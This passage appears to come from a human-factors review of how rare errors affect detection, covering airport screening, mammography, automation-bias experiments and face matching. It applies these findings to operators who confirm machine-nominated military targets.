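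*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-tracking study by McCarley and colleagues in which practice at baggage search made people much better at recognising a threat once they had looked at it, but no more likely to look at it in the first place. An operator whose software has already drawn a box round the object mainly needs to recognise it. But part of the improvement applied only to the images people had practised on, so practice on buses mislabelled as launchers may do little to help an operator when the software mislabels a crane as one.

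Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 screeners who had just finished training. The screeners searched X-ray images of bags in five blocks, with threats in half of the bags when they had full feedback and in at most 5% when they had none. They missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare. Wolfe describes the effect as similar to the one in untrained observers, and mentions some evidence that a burst of frequent threats with feedback helped the screeners too.

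Because feedback and prevalence changed together, it is unclear how much of the difference came from rarity. But in the experiments on dots and shapes, people without feedback reported rare items more readily, so withholding feedback probably did not cause the extra misses. A bigger limitation is that the participants were newly qualified staff taking a test, with no passengers in front of them and no risk of missing a real bomb.

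### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test session

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured missed cancers during routine screening. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 showing a cancer and 50 from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months they added these cases, under fictitious names, to the screening queue of a large academic hospital. Fourteen specialist radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. Each case was read by one radiologist, who learned that it was planted only when trying to file an abnormal report. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

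Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a session of about three hours. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the first two using the signal detection formulas.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
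| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. The images contained enough information to find the cancers. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The pattern also held when Evans and colleagues looked only at the six radiologists who took part in both phases, and when they removed any case that a radiologist had read twice.

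The criterion moved by 0.44 in the expected direction, but this shift cannot account for the whole rise in misses. If d′ had stayed at 1.8 and the criterion had moved enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20%, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. The rest of the rise looks like a loss of sensitivity, which the pooled search experiments did not show.

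Chance may explain some of the lower d′ in the clinic, since 15 misses among 50 cancers are compatible with a true miss rate from 19% to 44%. Treating 14 people with different criteria as a single observer also lowers the calculated d′. Or the radiologists may have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in the clinic, because they were busier or stopped searching sooner, as the two-threshold account of search predicts. Early stopping is the most worrying possibility for a confirming operator, because a trial with many false nominations would then overstate the operator's d′ as well as misestimate the criterion.

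### What else differed between the two settings

Prevalence was not the only difference between the clinic and the test session, because the radiologists knew the session was a test. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal experiment is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if even a tenth of their screening cases showed cancer, and nobody could have them read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that poor motivation cannot explain the extra misses in the clinic, because motivation should, if anything, have been higher there, where the patients seemed real.

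That is a fair answer to the worry about effort, but it ignores the consequences of a false alarm. A radiologist who reports a doubtful shadow in the clinic sends a woman for further tests. In the test session the same report had no consequences for anyone, so readers were freer to report shadows. This would lower the criterion even if prevalence had stayed the same. A missed cancer had no consequences in the session either, and it is hard to know the net effect of the two changes. For a cleaner comparison, Evans and colleagues suggest planting the same cases both in screening and among patients whom a first reader has already referred for a closer look, where cancer is much more common.

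A trial of confirming operators would have the same problem. In an enriched trial, false nominations are common and no strike follows from the operator's answer, but both conditions change in real use. The gap between 12% and 30% is therefore informative even though its causes are not separated. It shows roughly how far experts' test results can differ from their performance at work on the same images. An operator with the same gap would catch 88% of false nominations in the trial but 70% in use, and would accept two and a half times as many as the trial suggested.

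Wolfe goes further and suggests that perhaps half of the cancers missed in breast screening are missed because cancer is rare. He reasons that the 30% miss rate for the planted cases falls within the 20% to 30% that others have estimated for screening as a whole. This seems too quick, because it assumes that the test session differed from the clinic only in how common cancer was. The planted cases were also subtle, and some came from an earlier mammogram that a radiologist had read as normal, so their miss rate may not be typical of ordinary cancers. The readers had some machine advice too, since the images carried marks from computer-aided detection software. Still, Wolfe reports a similar rise in misses among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, so the finding does not depend on a single hospital's radiologists.

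### Overall accuracy and misses at one criterion

An earlier large laboratory study, published by David Gur and colleagues in 2003, appeared to contradict these findings. Observers looked for several kinds of abnormality in medical images at very different prevalence levels. Evans and colleagues report that prevalence did not change the observers' accuracy as Gur measured it. The apparent conflict comes largely from Gur's measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC).

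To draw this curve, a researcher asks observers how confident they are that each image is abnormal. The researcher then picks a cut-off, treats every rating above it as a report of an abnormality, and works out the share of abnormal images found and the share of normal images wrongly reported. Each possible cut-off gives one point on the curve. The area under the whole curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never ranks a normal image above an abnormal one. With two bell curves of equal width,

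AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion.

AUC does not depend on the criterion c. A confirming operator with d′ = 2 has an AUC of 0.92 whether the criterion is neutral, in which case the operator misses 16% of false nominations, or so strict that the operator misses 83%. A manufacturer could correctly report the same AUC in both cases.

Gur and colleagues reanalyzed their data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, in a way that Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a criterion shift. So Gur's observers could rank the images equally well at every prevalence and still change how much evidence they needed before calling one abnormal. AUC is useful for comparing displays or groups of operators because it does not depend on how willing people are to say "reject". But an operator has to accept or reject each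 nomination, and the number of false nominations that get through depends on how much evidence the operator needs before rejecting one.

Telling experts that abnormalities are common or scarce may matter less than making them so. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice. Half of the images showed something abnormal, but the researchers varied how many they told the radiologists to expect. One group, for instance, heard 9 before one reading and 15 before the other. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade report on the study, the expected number did not affect accuracy. This is weak evidence about rarity, because nine in thirty is far more common than the false nominations of a good classifier. But it fits the finding that people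 respond more to frequencies they have experienced than to those they have only read about. A confirming operator who hears in training that one nomination in fifty is false might behave much as before, then change after a few weeks of seeing almost no false nominations.

### Fictional threats in real baggage

Airports have a way of measuring detection during ordinary work that hospitals mostly lack. *Threat image projection* software takes a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife and merges it into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system says immediately whether the object was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag. The system records each projected item as found or missed. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection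 data* (2025), put the usual rate at 1% to 4% of bags. The projections serve as a test, and airports also hope that they keep screeners alert by making threats less rare. (In simulated breast screening, by contrast, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases brought no improvement in sensitivity over having two people read each case.)

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 fictional threats that software projected into images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The software added a threat to 2.9% of images, so the screeners must have looked at about 41 million images in all. No laboratory experiment on rare targets comes near that size, and the screeners were doing their real jobs.

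With enough projections, such data are good for identifying which screeners do better than others. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck. On average, a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, required 125 projections per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a poor score has consequences for the person, required 214. With projections in 2.9% of images, a screener has to view about 7,400 images to see 214 projections. The number of projections required rose over the four years because the average score rose, and screeners are hard to tell apart when nearly all of them score above 90%.

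Projection scores are probably linked, though not strongly, to how well screeners find real objects. The airport regularly sent people through security with hidden weapons or dummy bombs, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the same screeners' projection scores. Screeners whose score was one standard deviation above average had 46% higher odds of finding the hidden object, which would raise the chance of finding it from the airport's average of 79% to about 85%. Stephen Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

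Screeners at the airport found a larger share of the projections than of the objects in the covert tests, so a projection score should not be read as the share of real threats that a screener would catch. One likely reason for the difference is that some projections look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from an airport where the average score was 88%. They judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A projected weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Such problems affected 65% of the images where the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had placed the threat in a bag.

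Familiarity with the test images may also inflate screeners' scores. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 threat images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year, so a screener who works there long enough will see the same image again. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores rose over the four years because screeners got better at finding threats or because they came to recognize the images.

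They also had no usable data on false alarms. The system counted how many bags screeners stopped, but screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of water. Without a false-alarm rate, researchers cannot calculate d′ or the criterion, and a screener can earn a high score by pressing the button more often. Airports can tolerate some extra stops. Donnelly and colleagues note that screeners often look at an image for only about six seconds and may stop a bag because they cannot be sure it is safe, which usually leads to a search by hand. But a confirming operator who rejects every doubtful nomination may let a real missile launcher fire. If a military system planted false nominations and recorded only how many the operator caught, it would reward operators for rejecting more nominations without counting the real targets they wrongly rejected.

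More fundamentally, projection data describe detection only while projections are running. At this airport, a threat of some kind appeared in about one image in 35. The data include no period with the software switched off, so they cannot show how many threats the same screeners would miss if threats were as rare as real bombs. They also do not show how screeners react to a real bomb after thousands of fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is harmless once the system reports that no projection is present. An operator tested with planted false nominations could make the same mistake by rejecting an unplanted one, learning that it was not a test, and then deciding that the classifier must have been right.

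Running such a system also takes more discipline than installing it. GAO found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, had incomplete data on its X-ray operators' assessments, and that from 2009 to 2014 some airports had failed to report projection data. GAO recommended that TSA collect complete data and analyse them nationally, and TSA agreed.

### Covert tests and the 95% figure

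Writers on rare targets sometimes cite a much higher miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists to show how often professionals miss things that seldom appear. The 95% figure comes from a news report by Fishel and colleagues about covert tests at US airports. A press account of a government test is a poor basis for measuring a psychological effect. Even if the figure is right, rarity cannot be the whole explanation.

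Real threats are extremely rare at every airport, yet the results of covert tests vary widely. Police Magazine (2007) reported that in 2006 screeners at Los Angeles International missed fake bombs in 75% of 70 tests, and that those at Chicago O'Hare failed to catch the testers in 60% of 75 tests. Screeners at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied missed 21%. Fictional threats were more common there than real ones are anywhere, which may have helped, but differences in rarity are unlikely to explain miss rates ranging from 21% to 95%.

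Detection depends heavily on how well the tester hides the object. Buser and colleagues' statistical model implies that, at a given checkpoint and type of machine, an average screener would find about 82% of guns in the easiest tests, 61% in the medium ones and 35% in the hardest. Threats were equally rare at all three levels. Airport staff reviewed the difficulty ratings when they already knew each test's result, so the true differences may be somewhat smaller. A team trying to beat a checkpoint will favour the hard end of that range.

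Covert tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to reading X-ray images. In the tests in Los Angeles and Chicago, undercover agents posing as passengers carried the fake bombs. A covert test may depend on a body scanner, a pat-down or a hand search of the bag, and an officer can recognise a suspicious shape on the screen but a colleague can then fail to find the object in the bag. Management also matters. At a U.S. Senate hearing after the 95% figure became public, one speaker described the pressure to get passengers to their flights on time and said that a deliberate cut in the number of TSA workers had not worked out well.

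A rough calculation also suggests that rarity explains only a small part of the airport screeners' 95% miss rate. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the test session and 30% in the clinic, a shift of about 0.65 standard deviations on a bell curve. If rarity had shifted the screeners' miss rate by the same amount on that curve, they would still miss about 84% of hidden bombs when bombs were common. Measuring rarity's effect would require running the same covert tests at a checkpoint where hidden weapons turned up every few minutes, and the staff there would soon realise that something was going on.

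## Experiments on supervising automation that seldom fails

Screeners and radiologists search for themselves, with at most some advice from software. An operator who confirms targets that a machine has already nominated is more like an airline pilot watching an autopilot. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision since the late 1980s, in experiments where software does part of a job and a person has to notice when it goes wrong.

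In this research, *automation complacency* means monitoring or checking a machine too little. *Automation bias*, a term from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, means letting a machine's advice settle a decision that should rest on all the available information. Following wrong advice, such as accepting a false nomination, is called a *commission error*.

### Constant and changing reliability

An early experiment found little evidence of complacency. In 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display, some with software that warned of collisions but occasionally missed one. People with the software detected conflicts about as well as people without it. A likely reason is that watching the display was their only task.

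In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 volunteers across two experiments used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main condition, they steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. For some volunteers, the software detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or little more than half. For others, the share alternated between a high and a low level every ten minutes. Volunteers noticed 33% of the malfunctions the software missed when the share was constant, compared with 82% when it alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

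Those two figures compare constant reliability with changing reliability, so they do not isolate the effect of rarity. Failures were common for some people in the constant group, whose software missed almost half of all malfunctions. The result suggests that people stop watching software whose reliability stays the same, even when it is rather unreliable. A confirming operator might therefore be less alert after weeks of viewing the same massed armour than after viewing a mixture of scenes.

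May and colleagues tested the effect of reliability more directly, also in 1993, and found that people noticed more failures when the software failed more often, as one would expect from the search experiments. But even with unreliable software, people noticed fewer problems than they did when monitoring by hand. So people seem to miss some problems because software is doing the job at all, and more because it rarely fails. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson again linked high reliability to poorer monitoring, particularly when nobody had explained why the software behaved as it did. An operator who knows that a classifier tends to confuse cranes with launchers may therefore do better than one who knows only that it is 98% accurate.

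### Having something else to do

The most important limit on Parasuraman and colleagues' finding is that the volunteers detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the software's reliability, when system monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

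How much this limit protects a confirming operator depends on the job. An analyst in a headquarters who only reviews nominations is in roughly the safe condition, unlike a soldier who receives them from a small drone while watching the street and listening to the radio. But the analyst may also have a queue, and then the next nomination competes for attention with the current one.

Workload could also affect what operators know about the machine's reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) had people classify vessels with an automated aid and no other duties. It suggests that busier operators might stop tracking how reliable the aid is and fall back on an earlier estimate, though the study did not test this. If so, an operator who moved from the dense scene to the sparse one could go on assuming that one nomination in a thousand was false after the rate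 had risen to one in ten.

### One failure per person

Software that misses 12% of malfunctions is much less reliable than a real autopilot. Volunteers who see it fail every few minutes know from experience that it can fail, and most pilots don't have that experience. This objection is weaker for target confirmation, since 9.4% of nominations were false in the sparse scene worked out earlier, but it is serious for a classifier working where targets are plentiful.

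*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) describes an experiment with 30-minute sessions in which the automation failed only once. About half of the volunteers who were also steering and managing fuel noticed the failure. More of them noticed it when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Volunteers who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

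A third group of volunteers also did worse in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, even though they had only one task, a simple visual one that required them to stay alert. People can evidently lose concentration from monotony as well as from being busy. Checking a long run of nominations that are nearly all correct could easily be monotonous.

The single-failure design reproduces the surprise of a real failure, but each volunteer supplies only one yes or no, so "about half" is a share of people rather than a share of failures. It could mean that everyone had an even chance of noticing, or that only half of them were watching properly. A researcher also cannot work out anyone's sensitivity or criterion from a single event.

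Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the design to three sessions and used more realistic levels of reliability. Volunteers flew by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as the software became more reliable and as they gained experience with it. Displays that took more mental effort to interpret made the problem worse. These results are discouraging for target confirmation, because the operator has to judge whether a blurred vehicle is a launcher and may use the same system for months.

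Trust rose with reliability, and monitoring declined as trust rose. Bailey (2004) describes closely similar studies in the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, and reports that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often monitored less well overall. More reliable software deserves more trust, so these findings don't show that trusting it was a mistake. The correlation also doesn't show whether people watched less because they trusted the software or trusted it because they had seldom seen it fail.

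### Wrong advice and missing advice

In these monitoring experiments, volunteers had to notice, without any prompt, something the software had missed. An operator who confirms target nominations does get a prompt, but when the nomination is false, the prompt includes a wrong label.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure. Volunteers diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control task with an aid that was right on several trials in a row, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice without warning. When the aid disappeared, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell much further. Unlike in earlier comparisons, both groups had the same experience of perfect advice, so the difference should come from the kind of failure rather than from how much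 people expected one.

The 33% and "about half" figures from the monitoring experiments are therefore poor predictors of how often an operator would catch a false nomination. They might be too low, because a nomination prompts the operator to look, or too high, because none of the volunteers was shown a wrong answer.

Wickens and colleagues also point out that alarm research has found the opposite pattern, in which false alarms harm people's use of a system more than missed events do. A nomination is partly an alarm and partly advice. If half of the nominations are false, operators might stop trusting the queue, as people do with car alarms, and start rejecting real targets. If one in a thousand is false, a false nomination seems more like wrong advice than a false alarm.

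Trained professionals follow wrong advice too. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots in a simulator an aid that identified where ice was forming on the aircraft and, for some pilots, also recommended what to do. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, mainly because they followed it despite what they could feel in the controls. Their performance suffered more when the aid recommended an action. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated command-and-control decisions, where performance fell most when the aid recommended one specific option.

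### How many people accept the first wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, counted how many people accepted wrong advice and recorded what they had looked at first. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a component failed, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An aid displayed a diagnosis for 42 of the students, and the other 14 worked without the aid. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click open two to four readings and, for the hardest faults, also operate a control and watch the effect.

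The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and misdiagnosed the next. Of the 42 students, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the aid's wrong diagnosis, rather than the difficulty of the fault, evidently caused most of the errors.

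With so few students, the true share who would accept the diagnosis could be anywhere from about 29% to 58%. Earlier experiments with essentially the same simulation found shares between 21% and 75%. That range is too wide to predict anyone's catch rate, but it does show that a substantial minority of trained, recently warned people will accept a plain error.

The aid came in three versions that left different amounts of work to the student. The first gave only a diagnosis, and 43% of its users accepted the wrong one. The second also listed the necessary actions, and 50% of its users accepted the wrong diagnosis. The third and most automated version carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed, and 36% accepted. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. But in the blocks with automated support, students with the most automated version took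 about 21 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with 28 seconds in the other two groups. They also skipped more of the checks on the hardest faults. Pressing "accept" on a target nomination is most like using this version, because one click starts all the steps that follow.

An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) suggests the opposite. Its most automated aid put users *on* the loop rather than *in* it, acting by itself unless they vetoed it within a fixed time. These users spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses than users of a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues attribute part of this to timing. Confirming early saved no time with the veto aid, so its users lost none by checking. A fixed interval before a strike request goes forward could have the same effect on a confirming operator. The evidence for this is thin, because practice effects also confounded the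 comparison and slowing people down did not help in the search experiments.

### Looking without taking it in

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. The other seven had skipped at least one.

While the aid was right, students who would later catch the error spent about as long on each reading as students who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as people do when something doesn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who missed the error still looked at the readings but no longer took in what they saw.

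To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong, the simulation stopped and the student had to report which readings they had opened and what those had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened every reading they needed, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

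Some of these students may have misremembered what they saw. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right. They might have missed the low reading, or they might have noticed it, accepted the diagnosis anyway and then remembered the reading as normal. The second explanation is less likely because the questions came straight after the decision, but it's still possible. The unchanged pace in the first experiment supports the first explanation.

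Drawing a box around an object may do little to ensure that the operator notices details showing it has been misidentified, such as the stovepipe on a field kitchen labelled as a missile launcher.

### Fewer checks or a stricter criterion

A shift in criterion is the main explanation for the extra misses in the search experiments, while a lack of checking is the main explanation in the automation experiments. Both lower the catch rate, but an operator with a strict criterion accepts a false nomination after looking at the evidence and finding it too weak to justify rejecting it, whereas an operator who has stopped checking accepts it without having the evidence.

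Skipping checks can be as reasonable as a strict criterion. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and 2% of nominations are false, the operator spends 25 minutes checking to find each false one. If 0.1% are false, it takes more than eight hours. Whether this is worth it depends on the harm of a miss and on what else the operator could do with the time. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure alone does not prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor would check a reliable system only occasionally and would miss some failures. To call an operator complacent, one first has to say how much checking is enough. Manzey and colleagues did this by working out in advance which readings each diagnosis required.

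The two explanations predict different numbers of wrongful rejections. Suppose that an operator checks a share v of nominations and accepts the rest unchecked. Let h be the share of false nominations that the operator rejects after a check, and f the share of true ones. Then

catch rate = v·h

wrongful-rejection rate = v·f

With d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, an operator who checks everything catches 84% of false nominations and wrongly rejects 16% of true ones. If the operator checks only half, both rates halve, to 42% and 8%. If the operator instead checks everything but raises the criterion until the catch rate falls to 42%, only about 1.4% of true nominations are wrongly rejected. Someone who applied the usual formulas to the half-checking operator's results would get a d′ of 1.2 and might conclude that the imagery had become worse.

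Tiredness or harder images would also lower measured d′, so a fall in it doesn't prove that operators skipped checks. Watching how the operator reaches the decision, as Manzey and colleagues did, gives better evidence. Their experiments suggest three patterns to look for when an operator accepts a false nomination.

| What to observe | Stricter criterion | Skipped checks | Looking without taking it in |
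|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened before accepting | All that is needed | Some missing | All that is needed |
| Time spent on evidence that contradicts the label | Probably longer than usual | Little or none | Same as usual |
| Operator's report straight afterwards | Describes the contradiction | Cannot describe it | Cannot describe it, or describes what the label implies |

Confidence ratings would also help show why operators miss false nominations. After a criterion shift, operators should on average be less sure about the false nominations they accept than about the true ones, because they registered some of the evidence against the false ones. Operators who never looked should be equally sure about both. A tester could also display the second sensor's image automatically instead of leaving the operator to open it. If the catch rate recovered, skipped checks were the cause. Otherwise,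 the tester would still have to separate a strict criterion from inattention.

By these signs, nearly all 11 errors in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment were failures of attention, and only one student knowingly overrode the evidence. But the simulation's readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a student who took them in had little to judge, and the criterion could hardly matter. Drone imagery is often ambiguous, and an operator who studies it carefully may still be unsure. Both mechanisms probably operate in target confirmation, and the criterion probably matters more as the images get worse.

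Checking also depended on effort. In the first experiment, students completed 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest. Over the session they checked fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still checking a steady 93.5% of the essential ones. They seem to have been sensibly saving effort rather than becoming less vigilant. They could do this because they had learned in training which readings were essential. An operator facing an unfamiliar kind of false nomination may not know which detail shows that it is false, and could skip the one check that would have revealed it.

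### After the first wrong diagnosis

In the second experiment, the aid also made a mistake at the start of the session for half of the students. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier mistake | Accepted it, one earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
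| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

A single earlier mistake by the aid cut the share of students who accepted its final mistake from 20% to under 5%. Only nine students accepted it in one group and two in the other, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit is supported by how much students checked during the correct diagnoses that followed the earlier mistake, when those who had seen it opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline.

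Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The later result suggests that training in which the aid actually fails may be an exception. As with frequencies, experience seems to change behaviour more than a description does, since many students in the first experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis despite the warning. However, Wickens, Helleberg and Xu found no first-failure effect in 2002.

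The length of the run of correct advice made no reliable difference. If anything, fewer students accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. This counts against the idea that acceptance grows steadily as errors become rarer, and it conflicts with the decline that Bailey and Scerbo found over three sessions. The two studies can be reconciled if complacency takes longer than a couple of hours to build up, or if it affects monitoring for a silent failure more than checking a diagnosis on the screen. The groups are too small to show whether either explanation is right. Manzey and colleagues caution that effects which develop over months or years at work may look different when studied over a few hours.

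A trial with many false nominations can overstate how often operators would catch a rare one, because they are more likely to miss the first error than later ones. Suppose that operators accept 20% of first false nominations and 5% of all later ones, roughly as these students did. In a trial with 20 false nominations per operator, the catch rate would be about 94%, because 19 of the 20 come after the operator has learned that the machine makes mistakes. In the field, an operator would catch a first false nomination only 80% of the time. If the trial itself teaches operators to check, they may keep some of that benefit in the field, but nobody knows how much would last. The longest run between two wrong diagnoses in the experiment was 20 correct ones, whereas at a false-nomination rate of 0.1% an operator would see, on average, about a thousand correct nominations between false ones.

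## Experiments on checking an answer already proposed

A traveller who hands a passport to a border officer is claiming to be the person in the photograph. The officer checks this claim by comparing the two faces, without having to search for anything. The claim is nearly always true, and the officer has to notice the rare impostor. This is very close to confirming a target, except that a person rather than a machine makes the claim. An impostor corresponds to a false nomination, and the share of travellers who are impostors corresponds to the false-nomination rate.

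### Rare impostors

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, tested whether people miss a larger share of false identities when there are few of them. Volunteers saw a recent photograph beside a student ID photograph taken up to seven years earlier and decided whether both showed the same person. Each volunteer judged more than 200 pairs, according to Medical Xpress (2014), and the faces belonged to different people in either half of the pairs or a tenth of them. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, give the miss rate as 25% when mismatches were common and nearly 50% when they were rare. (Medical Xpress puts the lower figure at about 20%.)

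If a confirming operator's catch rate behaved the same way, it would fall from 75% to about 50%, a shift of about 0.67 standard deviations on a bell curve. Fleck and Mitroff's observers, who also had targets in 50% and then 10% of their displays, missed 10% of the tools at the higher rate and 19% at the lower, a shift of only 0.4 standard deviations. These figures are consistent with Papesh's statement in *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* (Scientific American) that the effect is far stronger with unfamiliar faces than in searches such as baggage screening.

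Comparing two photographs side by side requires no search, and neither does confirming a target when the vehicle already has a box drawn round it. The extra misses must come mostly from how people compare and judge what they see, so pointing operators to the right object would not prevent them.

However, observers in an earlier set of experiments detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or 50% of the pairs. Feedback may explain part of the difference in results, because Papesh and colleagues found in 2018 that rarity had an effect only when they gave participants feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals, likewise reports that explicit feedback shifted people's criterion when matches and mismatches were unequal in number. It adds that nobody could give such feedback at a real checkpoint, because if someone knew the truth about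 each traveller, there would be no need for a screener. The same is true of target confirmation, so operators would get full feedback mainly in training and trials.

The security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when they were rare. Years in the job don't seem to make people much better at matching faces either. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained people. German passport officers did beat novices in one study, but those who had been in the job longer did worse than newer recruits. The groups that reliably excel are professional facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to match faces. This suggests that an army choosing confirming operators should test candidates' ability directly instead of assuming that experience has produced it.

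*You shall not pass* describes three experiments that combined three rates of mismatch with three levels of feedback. It attributes the extra misses to a shift in criterion, meaning that people need less evidence to accept a match when impostors are rare. But in all three experiments, the area under the measured part of the receiver operating characteristic curve was smaller when mismatches were rare. In the standard model, shifting the criterion does not change this area, so people may also have become worse at telling the faces apart.

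When mismatches were rare, participants also made more of these errors with comparatively high confidence. This suggests that if a system asked operators how sure they were and sent only doubtful acceptances to a colleague, many accepted false nominations would not get a second look.

### Face-matching software

The experiments on identity documents varied how often the proposed answer was false. Few experiments have done this when a machine supplies the answer. Most studies of machine advice keep the machine's error rate fixed and find that people do worse when its answer is wrong than when it is right. These studies cannot show whether the same people would miss a larger share of the machine's errors if it made fewer.

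Airport e-gates use software that calculates how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Mueller and colleagues review the earlier experiments in which people saw such an answer while judging a pair of faces. In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann found that people were more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Mismatches were rare in their experiment, but the software was fictitious and erred far more often than real systems do. Howard and colleagues (2020) and Barragan and colleagues (2022) attached the labels "same" and "different" at random, so wrong labels must have been common. People still judged two faces to be more alike when the label was "same".

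Carragher and Hancock (2023) made the task more realistic by using a real system's scores. The system had made no errors on their images, so they created some by reversing its answers on the pairs nearest its threshold, keeping its accuracy above 90%. Half of the pairs were mismatches. Participants knew the system's exact accuracy, and most did better with it than without it. But they accepted errors and overruled many correct answers, so on average they did far worse than the system alone.

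Carragher and Hancock also found that people tended to struggle with the same pairs as the software. This supports the earlier suspicion that false nominations are harder to recognise than randomly chosen vehicles. A trial that used random lorries instead would therefore probably overstate the catch rate.

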